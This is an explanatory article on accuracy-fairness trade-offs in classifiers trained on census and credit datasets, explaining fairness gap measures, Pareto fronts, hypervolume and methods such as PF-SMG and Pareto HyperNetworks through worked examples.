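# Accuracy-fairness trade-offs on census and credit datasets: what Pareto fronts show about the cost of fairness constraints

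## The datasets, the fairness measures and the Pareto front

A classifier is a program that learns from past cases with known outcomes to sort new cases into classes, usually two. A bank might use one to predict which applicants will repay a loan. When the cases are people, a classifier trained only for accuracy often gives the favourable prediction to one group more than another, such as men more than women or older applicants more than younger ones. Engineers can narrow that difference by building a fairness constraint into the training or by adjusting the decisions afterwards. On the public datasets researchers use for testing, doing so usually lowers accuracy, the share of correct predictions. This is called the accuracy-fairness trade-off. A Pareto front is the curve showing the best accuracy available at each level of fairness.

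The sensitive attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that deleting it from the data does little to make a model fairer, because the model can infer it from other columns. In the census data described next, for example, the "relationship" column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife", which indicate a person's sex.

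### Four public datasets

Much of the evidence comes from a few old datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 fairness articles published between 2014 and mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult, 35 of German Credit, 19 of Bank and 11 of Default. All four are in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a free archive at the University of California, Irvine. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, describe the composition of each.

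The Adult dataset contains answers to a US census survey from March 1994. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) lists 48,842 people and 14 features, including age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. The label, which the classifier has to predict, is whether a person's income exceeded $50,000 a year. About a quarter of the sample had incomes above that level. Sex is a common sensitive attribute, and some papers use age or race, with race usually reduced to white and non-white. Many researchers drop the roughly 7% of records with missing values, which leaves 45,222 people.

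The Default dataset covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. *Default of Credit Card Clients* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2016) lists its 23 features, which include credit limit, sex, education, marital status, age, and six months of bills and repayments from April to September 2005. The label records whether the customer defaulted the following month, and 22% did. Studies usually compare men and women, though some compare groups by education or marital status. The positive label marks the bad outcome, so a model that "selects" a customer is flagging a likely defaulter.

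Bank comes from a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns to sell term deposits, which are savings locked away for a fixed period. The label is whether the client subscribed, which about 12% did. There is no column for sex, so researchers use marital status, or age split into 25 to 60 and everyone else. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* (2012) includes an older table of 45,211 clients and one of 41,188 clients with more features, which runs from May 2008 to November 2010. Two papers with results on "Bank" may therefore have used different data. *Learning the Pareto Front with HyperNetworks* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2020) tested a method on Adult, Default and Bank, and its training and test sets add up to 41,188 for Bank and to the cleaned 45,222 for Adult.

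German Credit, the smallest and oldest of the datasets, contains 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975, of which 700 turned out good and 300 bad. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) includes a cost matrix that treats accepting a bad risk as five times as bad as rejecting a good one, whereas plain accuracy weights the two errors equally. Age, split at 25, is a safer choice of sensitive attribute than sex, which many papers use, because nobody can recover sex from the column that supposedly records it, as a corrected release, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), explains.

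### Three ways to measure a gap

Most classifiers first compute a score, an estimate of the probability that a person has the positive outcome, and then accept everyone above some cut-off, or threshold. Write Y for the true outcome (1 or 0), Ŷ for the prediction and G for the group. What happens to the members of a group g then comes down to a few rates:

- Selection rate: SR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g), the share of the group that receives the positive prediction.
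- True positive rate: TPR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g, Y = 1), the same share among members whose true outcome is positive.
- False positive rate: FPR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g, Y = 0), the same share among members whose true outcome is negative.

Comparing two groups, a and b, gives the gaps that appear on the fairness axis of a front:

- Demographic parity gap = |SR(a) − SR(b)|
- Equal opportunity gap = |TPR(a) − TPR(b)|
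- Equalized odds gap = the larger of |TPR(a) − TPR(b)| and |FPR(a) − FPR(b)|

For a lender that treats repayment as the positive outcome, the demographic parity gap is zero when both groups get loans at the same rate. The equal opportunity gap is zero when people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. The equalized odds gap is zero when that is true both of people who would repay and of people who would default.

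Papers differ in how they name and calculate these measures. Le Quy and colleagues call demographic parity "statistical parity" in their survey, and Liu and Vicente (2020) call it "disparate impact" in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*. For equalized odds, the definition above uses the larger of the two differences, but Le Quy and colleagues add them, so their scale runs to 2 and their figures can be higher for the same model.

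In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) call demographic parity a stronger version of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", under which every group's selection rate must reach 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule uses the ratio of the rates, while the parity gap is the difference between them, and this can matter a good deal when few people are selected. Rates of 3% and 1% break the rule with a gap of only 2 points, while rates of 90% and 75% pass it with a gap of 15 points.

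Which outcome counts as positive also matters, but only for the equal opportunity gap. If Default is recoded so that repayment is the positive label, the demographic parity gap stays the same, and so does the equalized odds gap, because its two components swap. The equal opportunity gap becomes the former false positive gap. With the usual coding, the equal opportunity gap on Default compares how often the model correctly identifies defaulters among men and among women, whereas Hardt and colleagues proposed the measure with an advantageous outcome in mind, such as paying back a loan.

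If the groups differ in their base rates (the share of each group whose true outcome is positive), even a perfectly accurate classifier has a demographic parity gap equal to the difference in base rates. The next table gives that difference for each dataset, calculated from the group shares that Le Quy and colleagues report. The last column shows the accuracy of a model that always predicts the more common label.

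| Dataset | Groups | Share with the positive label | Parity gap of a perfect classifier | Accuracy of a constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | women / men | 11% / 31% | 20 points | 75% |
| Default | women / men | 21% / 24% | 3 points | 78% |
| Bank | married / unmarried | 10% / 14% | 4 points | 88% |
| German Credit | 25 or younger / older | 58% / 73% | 15 points | 70% |

On Adult, a perfect classifier would lose the least accuracy in reaching parity by wrongly predicting a high income for another 20% of the women. Women are about a third of the sample, so accuracy would fall from 100% to roughly 93.5%. On Default, the same change would lower accuracy by little more than one point. The accuracy lost to parity therefore differs between datasets partly for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

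The last column, the accuracy of a constant prediction, is the lowest accuracy a front can have at zero gap, because a constant prediction treats everyone alike and all three of its gaps are zero. When Le Quy and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple and common kind of classifier, on Default, it never predicted default. It scored 78.2% accuracy with gaps of zero on every measure, but it was useless for finding defaulters. On Bank, parity never has to lower a model's accuracy by more than the margin by which the model beats 88%. A small measured loss on such a dataset may only mean that there was little accuracy to lose.

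Actual models fall between these extremes, and their gaps can be far from the difference in base rates. The same logistic regression reached 78.6% accuracy on Adult with a demographic parity gap of 5.6 points, compared with a 20-point difference in base rates. The gap was small because the model predicted a high income for so few people of either sex. It correctly identified only about 30% of the high-income men and 32% of the high-income women.

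The three gaps also pull against one another, and a line of algebra shows why. Write p(g) for the base rate of group g. Then

SR(g) = p(g) × TPR(g) + (1 − p(g)) × FPR(g).

Suppose that a model satisfies equalized odds exactly, so that both groups have the same true positive rate T and the same false positive rate F. Their selection rates then differ by (p(a) − p(b)) × (T − F), where p(a) and p(b) are the groups' base rates. This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or T equals F. A model with T equal to F is no more likely to accept a person who would repay than one who would not, so when base rates differ, no useful model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds exactly.

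### Dominance, the front and hypervolume

Liu and Vicente frame the problem as minimising two functions of a model's parameters x at once: the expected prediction loss f₁(x) and the demographic parity gap f₂(x). Usually no single x minimises both. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of objective values (f₁, f₂) of the models that no other model dominates.

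Moving along the front always improves one objective and worsens the other. Mathematics alone can't determine which point is best, so choosing one requires a judgement about how much each objective matters. The definition extends to any number of objectives. Navon and colleagues use three, one for prediction and two for fairness, so their front is a surface.

A Pareto front also depends on which models are compared. On Adult, a richer family of models that includes the linear classifiers has a front at least as good as that of the linear classifiers alone. Published curves approximate these fronts using the models that researchers managed to train.

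Since a front is a set of points and not a number, comparing two of them takes some extra device. The usual one is hypervolume. Fix a reference point ρ that is bad on every objective, for instance an error of 100% together with a gap of 100 points. For a set S of points, with smaller values better on every axis,

HV(S) = volume of all points q for which some p in S satisfies p ≤ q ≤ ρ.

In two dimensions, each model and the reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the area that these rectangles cover together. A larger value is better. Dominated models add nothing because their rectangles lie inside those of other models. The value can only be interpreted relative to the reference point, which researchers choose separately for each experiment.

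### A worked example

Two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and a model sorts them into four bins by score. In each group, 90% of the applicants in the 0.9 bin would repay, and the scores for the other bins are equally accurate.

| Score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 40 |

The expected number of repayers is 58 in group A and 39 in group B. A lender who cares only about accuracy accepts the top two bins, whose scores are above one half. In group A, the expected number of correct decisions is 0.9 × 30 + 0.7 × 30 for the people accepted, plus 0.6 × 20 + 0.9 × 20 for the people refused, for a total of 78. The total for group B is 77, so overall accuracy is 155 out of 200, or 77.5%. The lender accepts 60 people from A and 30 from B, a demographic parity gap of 30 percentage points.

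To close the gap, the lender could also accept B's 0.4 bin. Each group then has 60 approved applicants, and accuracy falls to 74.5%. Accepting a randomly chosen half of that bin gives 76% accuracy and a gap of 15 points. The lender could instead reach parity by refusing A's 0.7 bin and leaving B unchanged, so that each group has 30 approved applicants, but accuracy then drops to 71.5%. Accepting all of B's 0.4 bin dominates this policy, with the same gap and three points more accuracy. Refusing A's 0.7 bin is an example of levelling down, because it takes loans away from 30 people in A without giving any to people in B.

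The two steps reduce accuracy by different amounts because the scores differ. Accepting someone from the 0.4 bin replaces a 60% chance of a correct decision with a 40% chance, a loss of 0.2. Refusing someone from the 0.7 bin loses 0.4, and either step narrows the gap by one point. A lender who wants parity with the smallest loss of accuracy should therefore always accept people from B's 0.4 bin. This makes the front a straight line from 77.5% accuracy at a gap of 30 points to 74.5% at a gap of zero, so closing the gap by one point lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point. A lender who only wants to meet the four-fifths rule can stop after accepting 18 people from the bin, when B's selection rate is 48% against A's 60% and accuracy is 75.7%.

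With error and gap as the axes and a reference point of 100% on both, the hypervolume of the whole front is about 0.771. The zero-gap model alone scores 0.745, and the most accurate model alone scores 0.543. Almost all of the area comes from reducing the gap, and hardly any from the choice of compromises in between. If the reference point moves to 30% on both axes, the zero-gap model covers only three quarters of the full area and the most accurate model covers none. Hypervolume can be used to rank methods that share a reference point, but it is a poor guide to how much a lender would gain from having the whole front.

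Now apply the other two measures to the same policies.

| Policy | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two bins in both groups | 77.5% | 30 | 24, against B | 24 |
| Also half of B's 0.4 bin | 76.0% | 15 | 8, against B | 8 |
| Also all of B's 0.4 bin | 74.5% | 0 | 7, against A | 12 |
| Top two bins for B, top bin for A | 71.5% | 0 | 12, against A | 12 |

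At the start, 48 of A's 58 expected repayers get a loan (83%), against 23 of B's 39 (59%). That is an equal opportunity gap of about 24 points against B. After the lender closes the demographic parity gap, 35 of B's 39 expected repayers get a loan (90%), and the equal opportunity gap is about 7 points against A. A lender who wanted to close the equal opportunity gap instead would have stopped earlier, after accepting about 23 of the 30 people in the bin, with an accuracy of 75.2%.

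Which models are Pareto-efficient depends on the fairness measure. The policy that accepts all of B's 0.4 bin is an end point of the demographic parity front, so no other policy dominates it. If the equalized odds gap is the fairness measure instead, the halfway policy dominates it, with higher accuracy (76% against 74.5%) and a smaller gap (8 points against 12).

The demographic parity gap also does not depend on which members of a group are accepted. Suppose the lender keeps A's 60 acceptances but chooses 60 of B's 100 applicants by lot. The gap is zero again, but accuracy falls to about 63%, and many of B's best applicants are refused loans while people who will probably default receive them.

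### Four views of the curve

Researchers disagree about how to use a curve like this and whether it measures anything real. Liu and Vicente would compute the whole front so that the decision-maker can see every available compromise before choosing one. Hardt and colleagues would train one score to be as accurate as possible, without fairness constraints, and then set thresholds on it separately for each group. Others blame the data. If past discrimination has distorted the labels or the sample, accuracy measured against them is suspect, as Fabris and colleagues warn, and the trade-off may be an artefact of the distortion. Still others distrust the fairness measure, because a small gap between groups can occur alongside harm to the people parity should protect, and a large gap can occur without any injustice.

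## The case for computing the whole front

Suppose a bank limits its model's demographic parity gap to 5 points and trains the most accurate model that meets this limit. In the worked example above, it would get 75% accuracy. The bank can't tell from that figure alone that full parity would have lowered accuracy by only another half a point, or that allowing a gap of 15 points would have raised it by one point.

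This is why Liu and Vicente object to fixing the limit first. They argue that most methods that build fairness into training require a decision-maker to say how much unfairness is tolerable before seeing how much accuracy would be lost, and that a reasonable limit varies between fairness measures and datasets. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, make the same case for neural networks. Their method produces a set of trained networks, from the most accurate to the fairest, from which a regulator, for example, could choose. Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning*, add that some users want to protect accuracy and will accept modest fairness, while others want strict fairness even if accuracy suffers.

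The argument for computing the whole front is that it gives the person choosing more information, so the argument can hold no matter which point on the curve is best. But the curve only helps that person if it lies close to the true front and its fairness axis tracks the real gap between groups, and both conditions are harder to meet than they sound.

### Surrogates for a parity gap

Training improves an objective by adjusting a model's parameters in small steps, guided by the objective's gradient, which lists its slope with respect to each parameter. A parity gap has no useful gradient because it depends on how many people in each group are above a cut-off. A tiny change in the parameters usually moves nobody across the cut-off, so the slope is zero, and when somebody does cross, the gap jumps. Accuracy has the same problem, and the standard solution is to train on log-loss, a smooth penalty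 that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the true outcome. The parity gap also needs a smooth substitute, called a surrogate.

Liu and Vicente use a covariance that Zafar and colleagues proposed in 2017. Let φ(z) = c·z + b be the raw output of a linear classifier for a person with features z. The classifier selects the person if φ(z) is positive. Code the sensitive attribute a as 0 or 1, and write ā for its average over the N people in the data. If the raw output is independent of the group, its covariance with a is zero, so the surrogate is the squared covariance:

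f₂ = [ (1/N) Σ (aⱼ − ā) φ(zⱼ) ]²

Splitting the sum by group shows what this measures. Each member of group 1 has weight 1 − ā and each member of group 0 has weight −ā, which gives

(1/N) Σ (aⱼ − ā) φ(zⱼ) = ā(1 − ā)(m₁ − m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average raw outputs of the two groups. The covariance is therefore the difference in average raw output, multiplied by a constant that depends only on group sizes. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives an equivalent constraint by a different route, replacing the jump at the cut-off with a straight line.

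Equal averages do not guarantee equal selection rates. Take two groups of four people:

| | Raw outputs | Average | Selection rate | Average of tanh surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | 75% | 0.746 |
| Group B | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 25% | 0.250 |

The covariance is zero and the true gap is 50 points. The last column shows the alternative of Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*. They replace the jump with

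t(φ) = tanh(c · max(0, φ)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Anyone below the cut-off counts as 0, and anyone well above it counts as almost 1. The surrogate is the difference between the groups' averages of t, which is 0.496 here, against a true gap of 0.5. As c grows, t approaches the exact jump, but its gradient becomes less useful for training. Padh and colleagues settled on c = 3 after trying it out.

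The tanh surrogate also has weaknesses. With c = 3, a person whose raw output is 0.1 counts as only 0.29 of a selection, so training can shrink the surrogate by leaving people barely above the cut-off. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) similarly reports that limits on the gap itself tend to produce models with many raw outputs close to zero, so that slight changes in the data flip decisions and undo the parity. The covariance surrogate can fail differently. In an example from the same paper, the model that minimises the covariance-based objective is close to one with all coefficients at zero, which is perfectly fair but useless for prediction. Padh and colleagues guard against such constant models by mixing a little log-loss into the fairness objective. In tests on four datasets, their method lost the least accuracy of those compared and, with one marginal exception, had a smaller gap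 than any method that matched its accuracy.

A surrogate can also reach zero on real data while the gap it approximates remains. The COMPAS dataset records whether US criminal defendants reoffended within two years. Liu and Vicente trained a model on 5,278 black and white defendants, with "did not reoffend" as the positive label, and tried to equalise the rate at which it wrongly predicted that non-reoffenders would reoffend. Under the most accurate model, this rate was 35% for black defendants and 17.5% for white defendants. With the surrogate at zero, the rates were 28% and 23%, a gap of 5 points. Liu and Vicente suspect that the sample was too small to estimate the covariance well, but that can hardly be the whole explanation, because they trained and tested on the same people. Their surrogate for this measure averages how far below the cut-off the wrongly marked people fall, and two groups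 can have the same average but different numbers of errors.

The covariance was a better surrogate on Adult, where it rose and fell with the true demographic parity gap. Decision-makers should still use a chart of the true gap to see how much accuracy they would lose by narrowing it, and use the surrogate only for training.

### Penalties, limits and Chebyshev weights

The most common way to train a fairer model is to minimise

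error(θ) + λ × unfairness(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and λ sets the size of the penalty. Each λ gives one model, so repeating the training with many values should trace a front. Wei and Niethammer point out that this is linear weighting, the simplest way to turn several objectives into one, and that it can miss large parts of a front. A small case shows how. Suppose that only three models are available:

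| Model | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| P | 15% | 20 points |
| Q | 18% | 11 points |
| R | 20% | 0 points |

None of the three dominates another, so all are on the front. Their penalised totals are 15 + 20λ for P, 18 + 11λ for Q and 20 for R. Q has a lower total than P only if λ is above 1/3, and a lower total than R only if λ is below 2/11, or about 0.18. No λ meets both conditions, so Q is never chosen. As λ increases, the result switches from P to R at λ = 1/4.

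At 18% error, the straight line from P to R has a gap of 8 points. Q has a gap of 11 points, so it lies farther than the line from the ideal of no error and no gap. Where a front bulges away from the ideal like this, it is concave, and linear weights skip that stretch no matter how finely they are varied.

The epsilon-constraint method does find Q. It minimises the error subject to a limit ε on the gap, then repeats the training with other limits. Any ε from 11 to just under 20 points yields Q. A single run uses the fixed constraint that Liu and Vicente criticise, but a sweep over many limits gives a front. The drawback is that every limit needs its own optimisation, and many of the results may be redundant.

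Chebyshev weighting, which Wei and Niethammer prefer, keeps the weights but changes how they combine the objectives. Find the best value that each objective can reach alone, here 15% error and a gap of zero. Then minimise the larger of the two weighted shortfalls:

max{ w₁ × (error − 15), w₂ × gap }

With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, this equals 20 for P, 11 for Q and 15 for R, so Q, which has the lowest value, is the solution. Every point on a front, concave or not, is the solution for some choice of weights. But a Chebyshev solution may not be on the front, because it may tie with another model on one objective and lose to it on the other, though no model can beat it on both.

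Wei and Niethammer tested the method on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute. They first rescaled both objectives to a common range, because otherwise the weights would mostly reflect the units. They split the data into training and test halves 100 times and trained a network for each of 15 weights on every split, for a total of 1,500 networks. They measured fairness by the estimated causal effect of sex on the predictions among people whose other features could plausibly belong to either sex. The front contained 44 non-dominated networks. For comparison, they trained another 1,500 networks with an adversarial penalty, which penalizes a network when a second network can accurately predict people's sex from its predictions. Only 13 of those 1,500 were non-dominated.

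It's hard to credit the whole difference to the Chebyshev formula. The adversarial networks were never trained on the causal measure used to plot them, and a cleaner test would have put linear weights on that same measure. Also, 44 out of 1,500 is not many. Wei and Niethammer say that the Chebyshev method still often produced dominated models and that many different weights gave nearly identical models. They think the dominated models probably arose because deep networks are hard to train to a true optimum.

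How much the shape matters depends on whether real fairness fronts are concave. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) states that linear weights are enough if the losses are convex functions of the parameters and at least one is strictly convex. Sweeping the weights can then get arbitrarily close to every point on the front. Log-loss for a linear classifier and the squared covariance are both convex, so a plain penalty is a good way to trace the front for that pair of surrogates. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, or for true errors and true gaps.

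Schmucker, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving*, found a concave front on Adult. They were tuning small neural networks by choosing settings, such as layer sizes, that are fixed before training. Their method starts many networks with different settings, trains each one briefly, and continues with only the most promising third, repeating the cut as training goes on. Of the several ways they compared to pick that third, selection by dominance, with a preference for candidates that spread out along the front, recovered the front of error against demographic parity gap better than selection by weighted scores. They attribute the poor results of linear weights to the front's concave shape.

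Their own results make this explanation look incomplete. The selection rule that did worst on Adult was ParEGO, which is essentially Chebyshev weighting with a small linear term added and should handle a concave front. The choice of rule also made little practical difference. When Schmucker and colleagues looked for the most accurate network with a gap of at most 10 points, every selection rule and random search had an average error between 16.4% and 16.7%.

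*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), however, plots overall error against the error of the worst-off group on the Portuguese bank marketing data and finds a convex curve in log-loss and a similar one in classification error. This doesn't contradict the Adult result, because the fairness measure is different, but it suggests checking the front's shape before assuming that linear weights will fail.

A lender can also get around concavity by choosing between models at random. Applying model P to a random 40% of applicants and model R to the other 60% would give an expected error of 18% and a gap of 8 points, which dominates Q. Randomising between two models can reach any point on the straight line between them, and the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues returns randomised classifiers of this kind. But a lender who has to explain each refusal may not want chance to decide which model judged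 the applicant. If the lender needs one fixed model, Q is a real option, and a search that uses linear weights will miss it.

Tanji and colleagues have a separate objection to penalties. They trained logistic regressions on three samples of US census employment data, increasing a penalty for unequal treatment of similar individuals, and recorded the prediction loss for men and for women. The penalised models moved well away from the best achievable pairs of losses, so another model would have predicted better for one sex without predicting worse for the other. This can happen even to a model on the accuracy-fairness front, because the alternative may have a larger fairness gap. A front that plots only total accuracy against that gap can't show this.

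### Descending on several objectives at once

Multi-gradient descent needs no weights from the user. At each step it calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for every objective and looks for weights αᵢ, none negative and together equal to 1, that make the combined vector as short as possible:

minimise ‖ α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₘgₘ ‖²

If the shortest vector has nonzero length, a small step against it improves all the objectives at once. If its length is zero, the gradients cancel out and no small step improves every objective. The point then satisfies a necessary condition for being on the front, though this isn't sufficient for non-convex objectives.

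For example, suppose the gradient of the prediction loss is (2, 0) and the gradient of the fairness surrogate is (−1, 1). Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5). A step against it lowers the loss but, to a first approximation, leaves the surrogate unchanged, because (0.5, 0.5) is at right angles to (−1, 1). The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is (0.2, 0.6), with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A step against that vector lowers both objectives at the same rate. The weights change from step to step because the gradients change.

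The scale of the objectives still matters because the size of each gradient affects the result. Padh and colleagues therefore divide each gradient by its objective's value at the start of training. The procedure also stops at a single point, and the user has little control over which one. Kamani and colleagues give the user more control by adding a preference vector π, which contains a weight for the importance of each objective, and steering towards the point where π₁h₁ = π₂h₂ = …, where hᵢ is the value of objective i. An objective with a higher weight then has a lower value there. Navon and colleagues instead train one network that covers the whole front in a single run.

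### PF-SMG and its results on Adult

Liu and Vicente's algorithm, PF-SMG (Pareto front stochastic multi-gradient), makes use of randomness. Like most modern training, it estimates gradients from random batches of data, so two runs from the same starting point end in different places. That would be a nuisance for anyone who wanted one model, but it helps to spread points along a front. The algorithm works as follows:

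1. Start with a short list of random parameter settings (five in their experiments).
2. Add slightly perturbed copies of every point on the list.
3. From each point, make several short runs of multi-gradient descent, just two or three steps long on Adult, and add the end points to the list.
4. Delete every point that another point on the list dominates.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list exceeds 1,500 points or some chain of steps exceeds 1,000.

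The algorithm also removes points from crowded stretches of the front, so that the list doesn't fill up with near-copies. As it runs, it uses larger batches and smaller steps, which makes the later moves more precise. When new data arrives, it can start from the existing list. In a preliminary test, Liu and Vicente added the Adult dataset 2,000 people at a time, and the successive fronts approached the one for the whole dataset. Existing theory covers convergence to a single point on the front, but they know of no proof, under reasonable assumptions, that a method like this converges to the whole front.

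The main experiment used the 45,222 complete records of Adult, with 60% for training, 10% for choosing the algorithm's settings and 30% for testing. The model was a logistic regression whose inputs included marital status and relationship but not sex. Accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points lower for a model with almost no demographic parity gap by sex than for the most accurate model on the front, which amounts to roughly 200 extra mistakes among the 13,600 people in the test set.

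This is far less than the 6.5 points a perfect classifier would lose on the same data. An ordinary model's predictions are uncertain for many people near its cut-off, and changing those predictions lowers accuracy only slightly. Liu and Vicente also tested whether the small share of women in the data caused the conflict between the objectives. They retrained on samples with equal numbers of women and men, and the conflict didn't ease at all.

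They compared PF-SMG with the epsilon-constraint method on 40 problems, half of them synthetic and half drawn from Adult. The rival method spread its limits evenly between zero and the covariance of the most accurate model, 100 limits for each Adult problem. Four criteria matter here:

| Criterion | What it measures | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | Share of a method's points that remain non-dominated when both fronts are pooled | Epsilon-constraint, slightly |
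| Spread | Size of the largest hole in the front, and evenness of spacing | PF-SMG |
| Hypervolume | Quality and coverage together | PF-SMG |
| Computing time | Processor time per non-dominated point | PF-SMG |

So the individual models from the epsilon-constraint method were, if anything, a little better, but PF-SMG covered the front more evenly and with less computation. The time measure somewhat favoured PF-SMG, because between 70% and 80% of the points that the epsilon-constraint method produced were dominated, and these used processor time without counting as results. Someone who already knows the gap they can accept has little reason to switch to PF-SMG, but it is the better choice for seeing the whole curve, at least among methods that train linear models on this surrogate. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, later compared it on Adult with group-specific thresholds,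 which they prove to be the form of the best possible front.

### More than two objectives

A lender may care about fairness by both sex and race, or about more than one definition of fairness. Using limits is awkward in these cases because someone has to set a separate one for each gap without knowing how the gaps interact. Liu and Vicente consider the ability to handle any number of objectives one of the main advantages of their approach.

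The Adult dataset records race in five categories. Liu and Vicente compute a squared covariance for each category and minimise the largest, smoothing the maximum so that it has a gradient. Optimising for accuracy alone disadvantaged the American-Indian, Black and Other groups. The comparison with the epsilon-constraint method was more mixed for race than for sex. Each method's front was better in some places, but PF-SMG's again covered a wider range of trade-offs.

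They then minimised prediction loss, the surrogate for sex and the surrogate for race together. The resulting front is a surface, and it shows that removing the disparity by sex on this dataset does not conflict with removing the disparity by race. Two separate curves, one for sex and one for race, could not have shown this. Liu and Vicente caution that other datasets may behave differently.

Padh and colleagues also trained for both attributes on Adult, using a small neural network and reducing race to two groups. From a single training run, they kept every version of the network that no other version dominated. The resulting front had a hypervolume of 0.60. Training on the sum of the three losses gave 0.30, no better than the 0.31 of a network trained without a fairness objective. On COMPAS the difference was much smaller, 0.61 against 0.55. The sum of losses is a weak baseline, though,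 because it is linear weighting with one fixed set of weights. A sweep over many weights might have done much better.

Another pair of fairness objectives is parity between groups and consistency, which requires that similar people get similar predictions. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) computes fronts for these two objectives and accuracy. On Adult, consistency could improve without reducing accuracy or parity, but improving parity always reduced accuracy.

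When several fairness measures are applied to the same attribute, the conflicts between them depend on the position along the front. Liu and Vicente combined demographic parity with equal opportunity on COMPAS. At the low-accuracy end, one model minimised the surrogates for both measures, as a constant prediction would. At high accuracy, the two surrogates rose together. They found a small front between the two measures, where improving one worsened the other, only at middling accuracy. Padh and colleagues also trained for both measures at once. On Adult, this worked almost as well as training for one at a time. On COMPAS, the equal opportunity gap was small but the demographic parity gap was not, which they attribute to the groups' different base rates.

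In *Discovering Trade-offs in Fairness and Accuracy*, Chowdhry, Aishwaryaprajna and colleagues paired accuracy with each of six fairness measures in turn on German Credit. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients and so can work with the true gap directly instead of a surrogate. It keeps a population of 40 logistic regressions, mixes and randomly alters their coefficients, and retains the best according to dominance. An ordinary logistic regression on the same data reached 75% accuracy, with a demographic parity gap of about 12 points between men and women.

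Five of the six fronts were almost flat. Between the fairest and the most accurate model, the demographic parity gap grew from zero to at most 2 points, and the equal opportunity gap stayed below a tenth of a point. The exception was the gap in false positive rates, which here is the difference in how often the model approves men and women who turn out to be bad risks. It rose from zero to 7 points as accuracy went from 70% to 72%. Chowdhry and colleagues conclude that an assumed trade-off between fairness and accuracy need not exist.

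German Credit is a poor dataset for establishing that. The fair end of the false positive front has 70% accuracy, no better than predicting the same outcome for every applicant. The dataset is small, and Chowdhry and colleagues don't say whether they measured the accuracies on their fronts using loans held out from training. They also relied on the column that can't be used to recover applicants' sex, so the flat fronts describe a gap between two groups that are not men and women.

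## Training one network to produce every trade-off

The methods described so far give the decision-maker a list of finished models, and getting a trade-off that isn't on the list requires more training. Navon and colleagues point out that the number of models needed to cover a front grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and that people may not know which trade-off they want before training, or may need a different one later. They therefore train a single network that can produce a classifier for any trade-off on request. A lender could then choose or change the trade-off after training, with the whole curve in view.

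### Pareto HyperNetworks

A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the set of weights of another network. In a Pareto HyperNetwork, the input is a preference vector and the output is a complete classifier. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random preference vector r = (r₁, …, rₘ), with no negative entries and a sum of 1, from a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution for random shares of a whole.
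2. Feed r into the hypernetwork h, whose own parameters are θ. The output φ = h(r; θ) contains all the weights of a classifier.
3. Run that classifier on a batch of training data and compute its losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ.
4. Combine the gradients of the losses, trace the result back through φ to θ, and adjust θ.

Training changes only θ, because the classifier has no trainable parameters of its own. Each step improves θ for one preference vector and also affects the classifiers for all the others.

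The Dirichlet distribution has a parameter α that controls how lopsided the draws are. Navon and colleagues use α = 0.2, which favours the extremes. With three objectives, about 45% of draws put more than 90% of the weight on a single objective, compared with 3% if all vectors were equally likely. The hypernetwork therefore trains heavily on trade-offs near the ends of the front.

The two versions differ only in step 4. The linear version minimises the weighted sum r₁ℓ₁ + … + rₘℓₘ, so it has the usual weakness of linear weights on concave fronts. Navon and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, the best classifier changes smoothly as r changes, which makes it plausible for one network to learn the whole mapping. They also acknowledge that training can get stuck at a θ where the gradients cancel on average across preference vectors even though the individual classifiers are not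 optimal. This didn't seem to happen in their experiments.

The exact-ray version uses r to define a target point on the front. As in the method of Kamani and colleagues, the target is the point where the weighted losses rᵢℓᵢ are all equal. Points that meet this condition lie on a ray from the origin, so the target is where that ray meets the front. The method searches for it using EPO (Exact Pareto Optimal search), an algorithm Mahapatra and Rajan published in 2020. At each step, EPO combines the gradients to either lower all the losses or move them closer to the ray. This works on concave fronts too, but it is slower because it requires solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

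To let users choose any trade-off, the hypernetwork has to work for preference vectors that were not used in training. Navon and colleagues tested this on a robotics dataset with seven objectives, training on one grid of vectors and testing on another as far from the first as possible. The hypervolume fell from 0.7337 to 0.7336.

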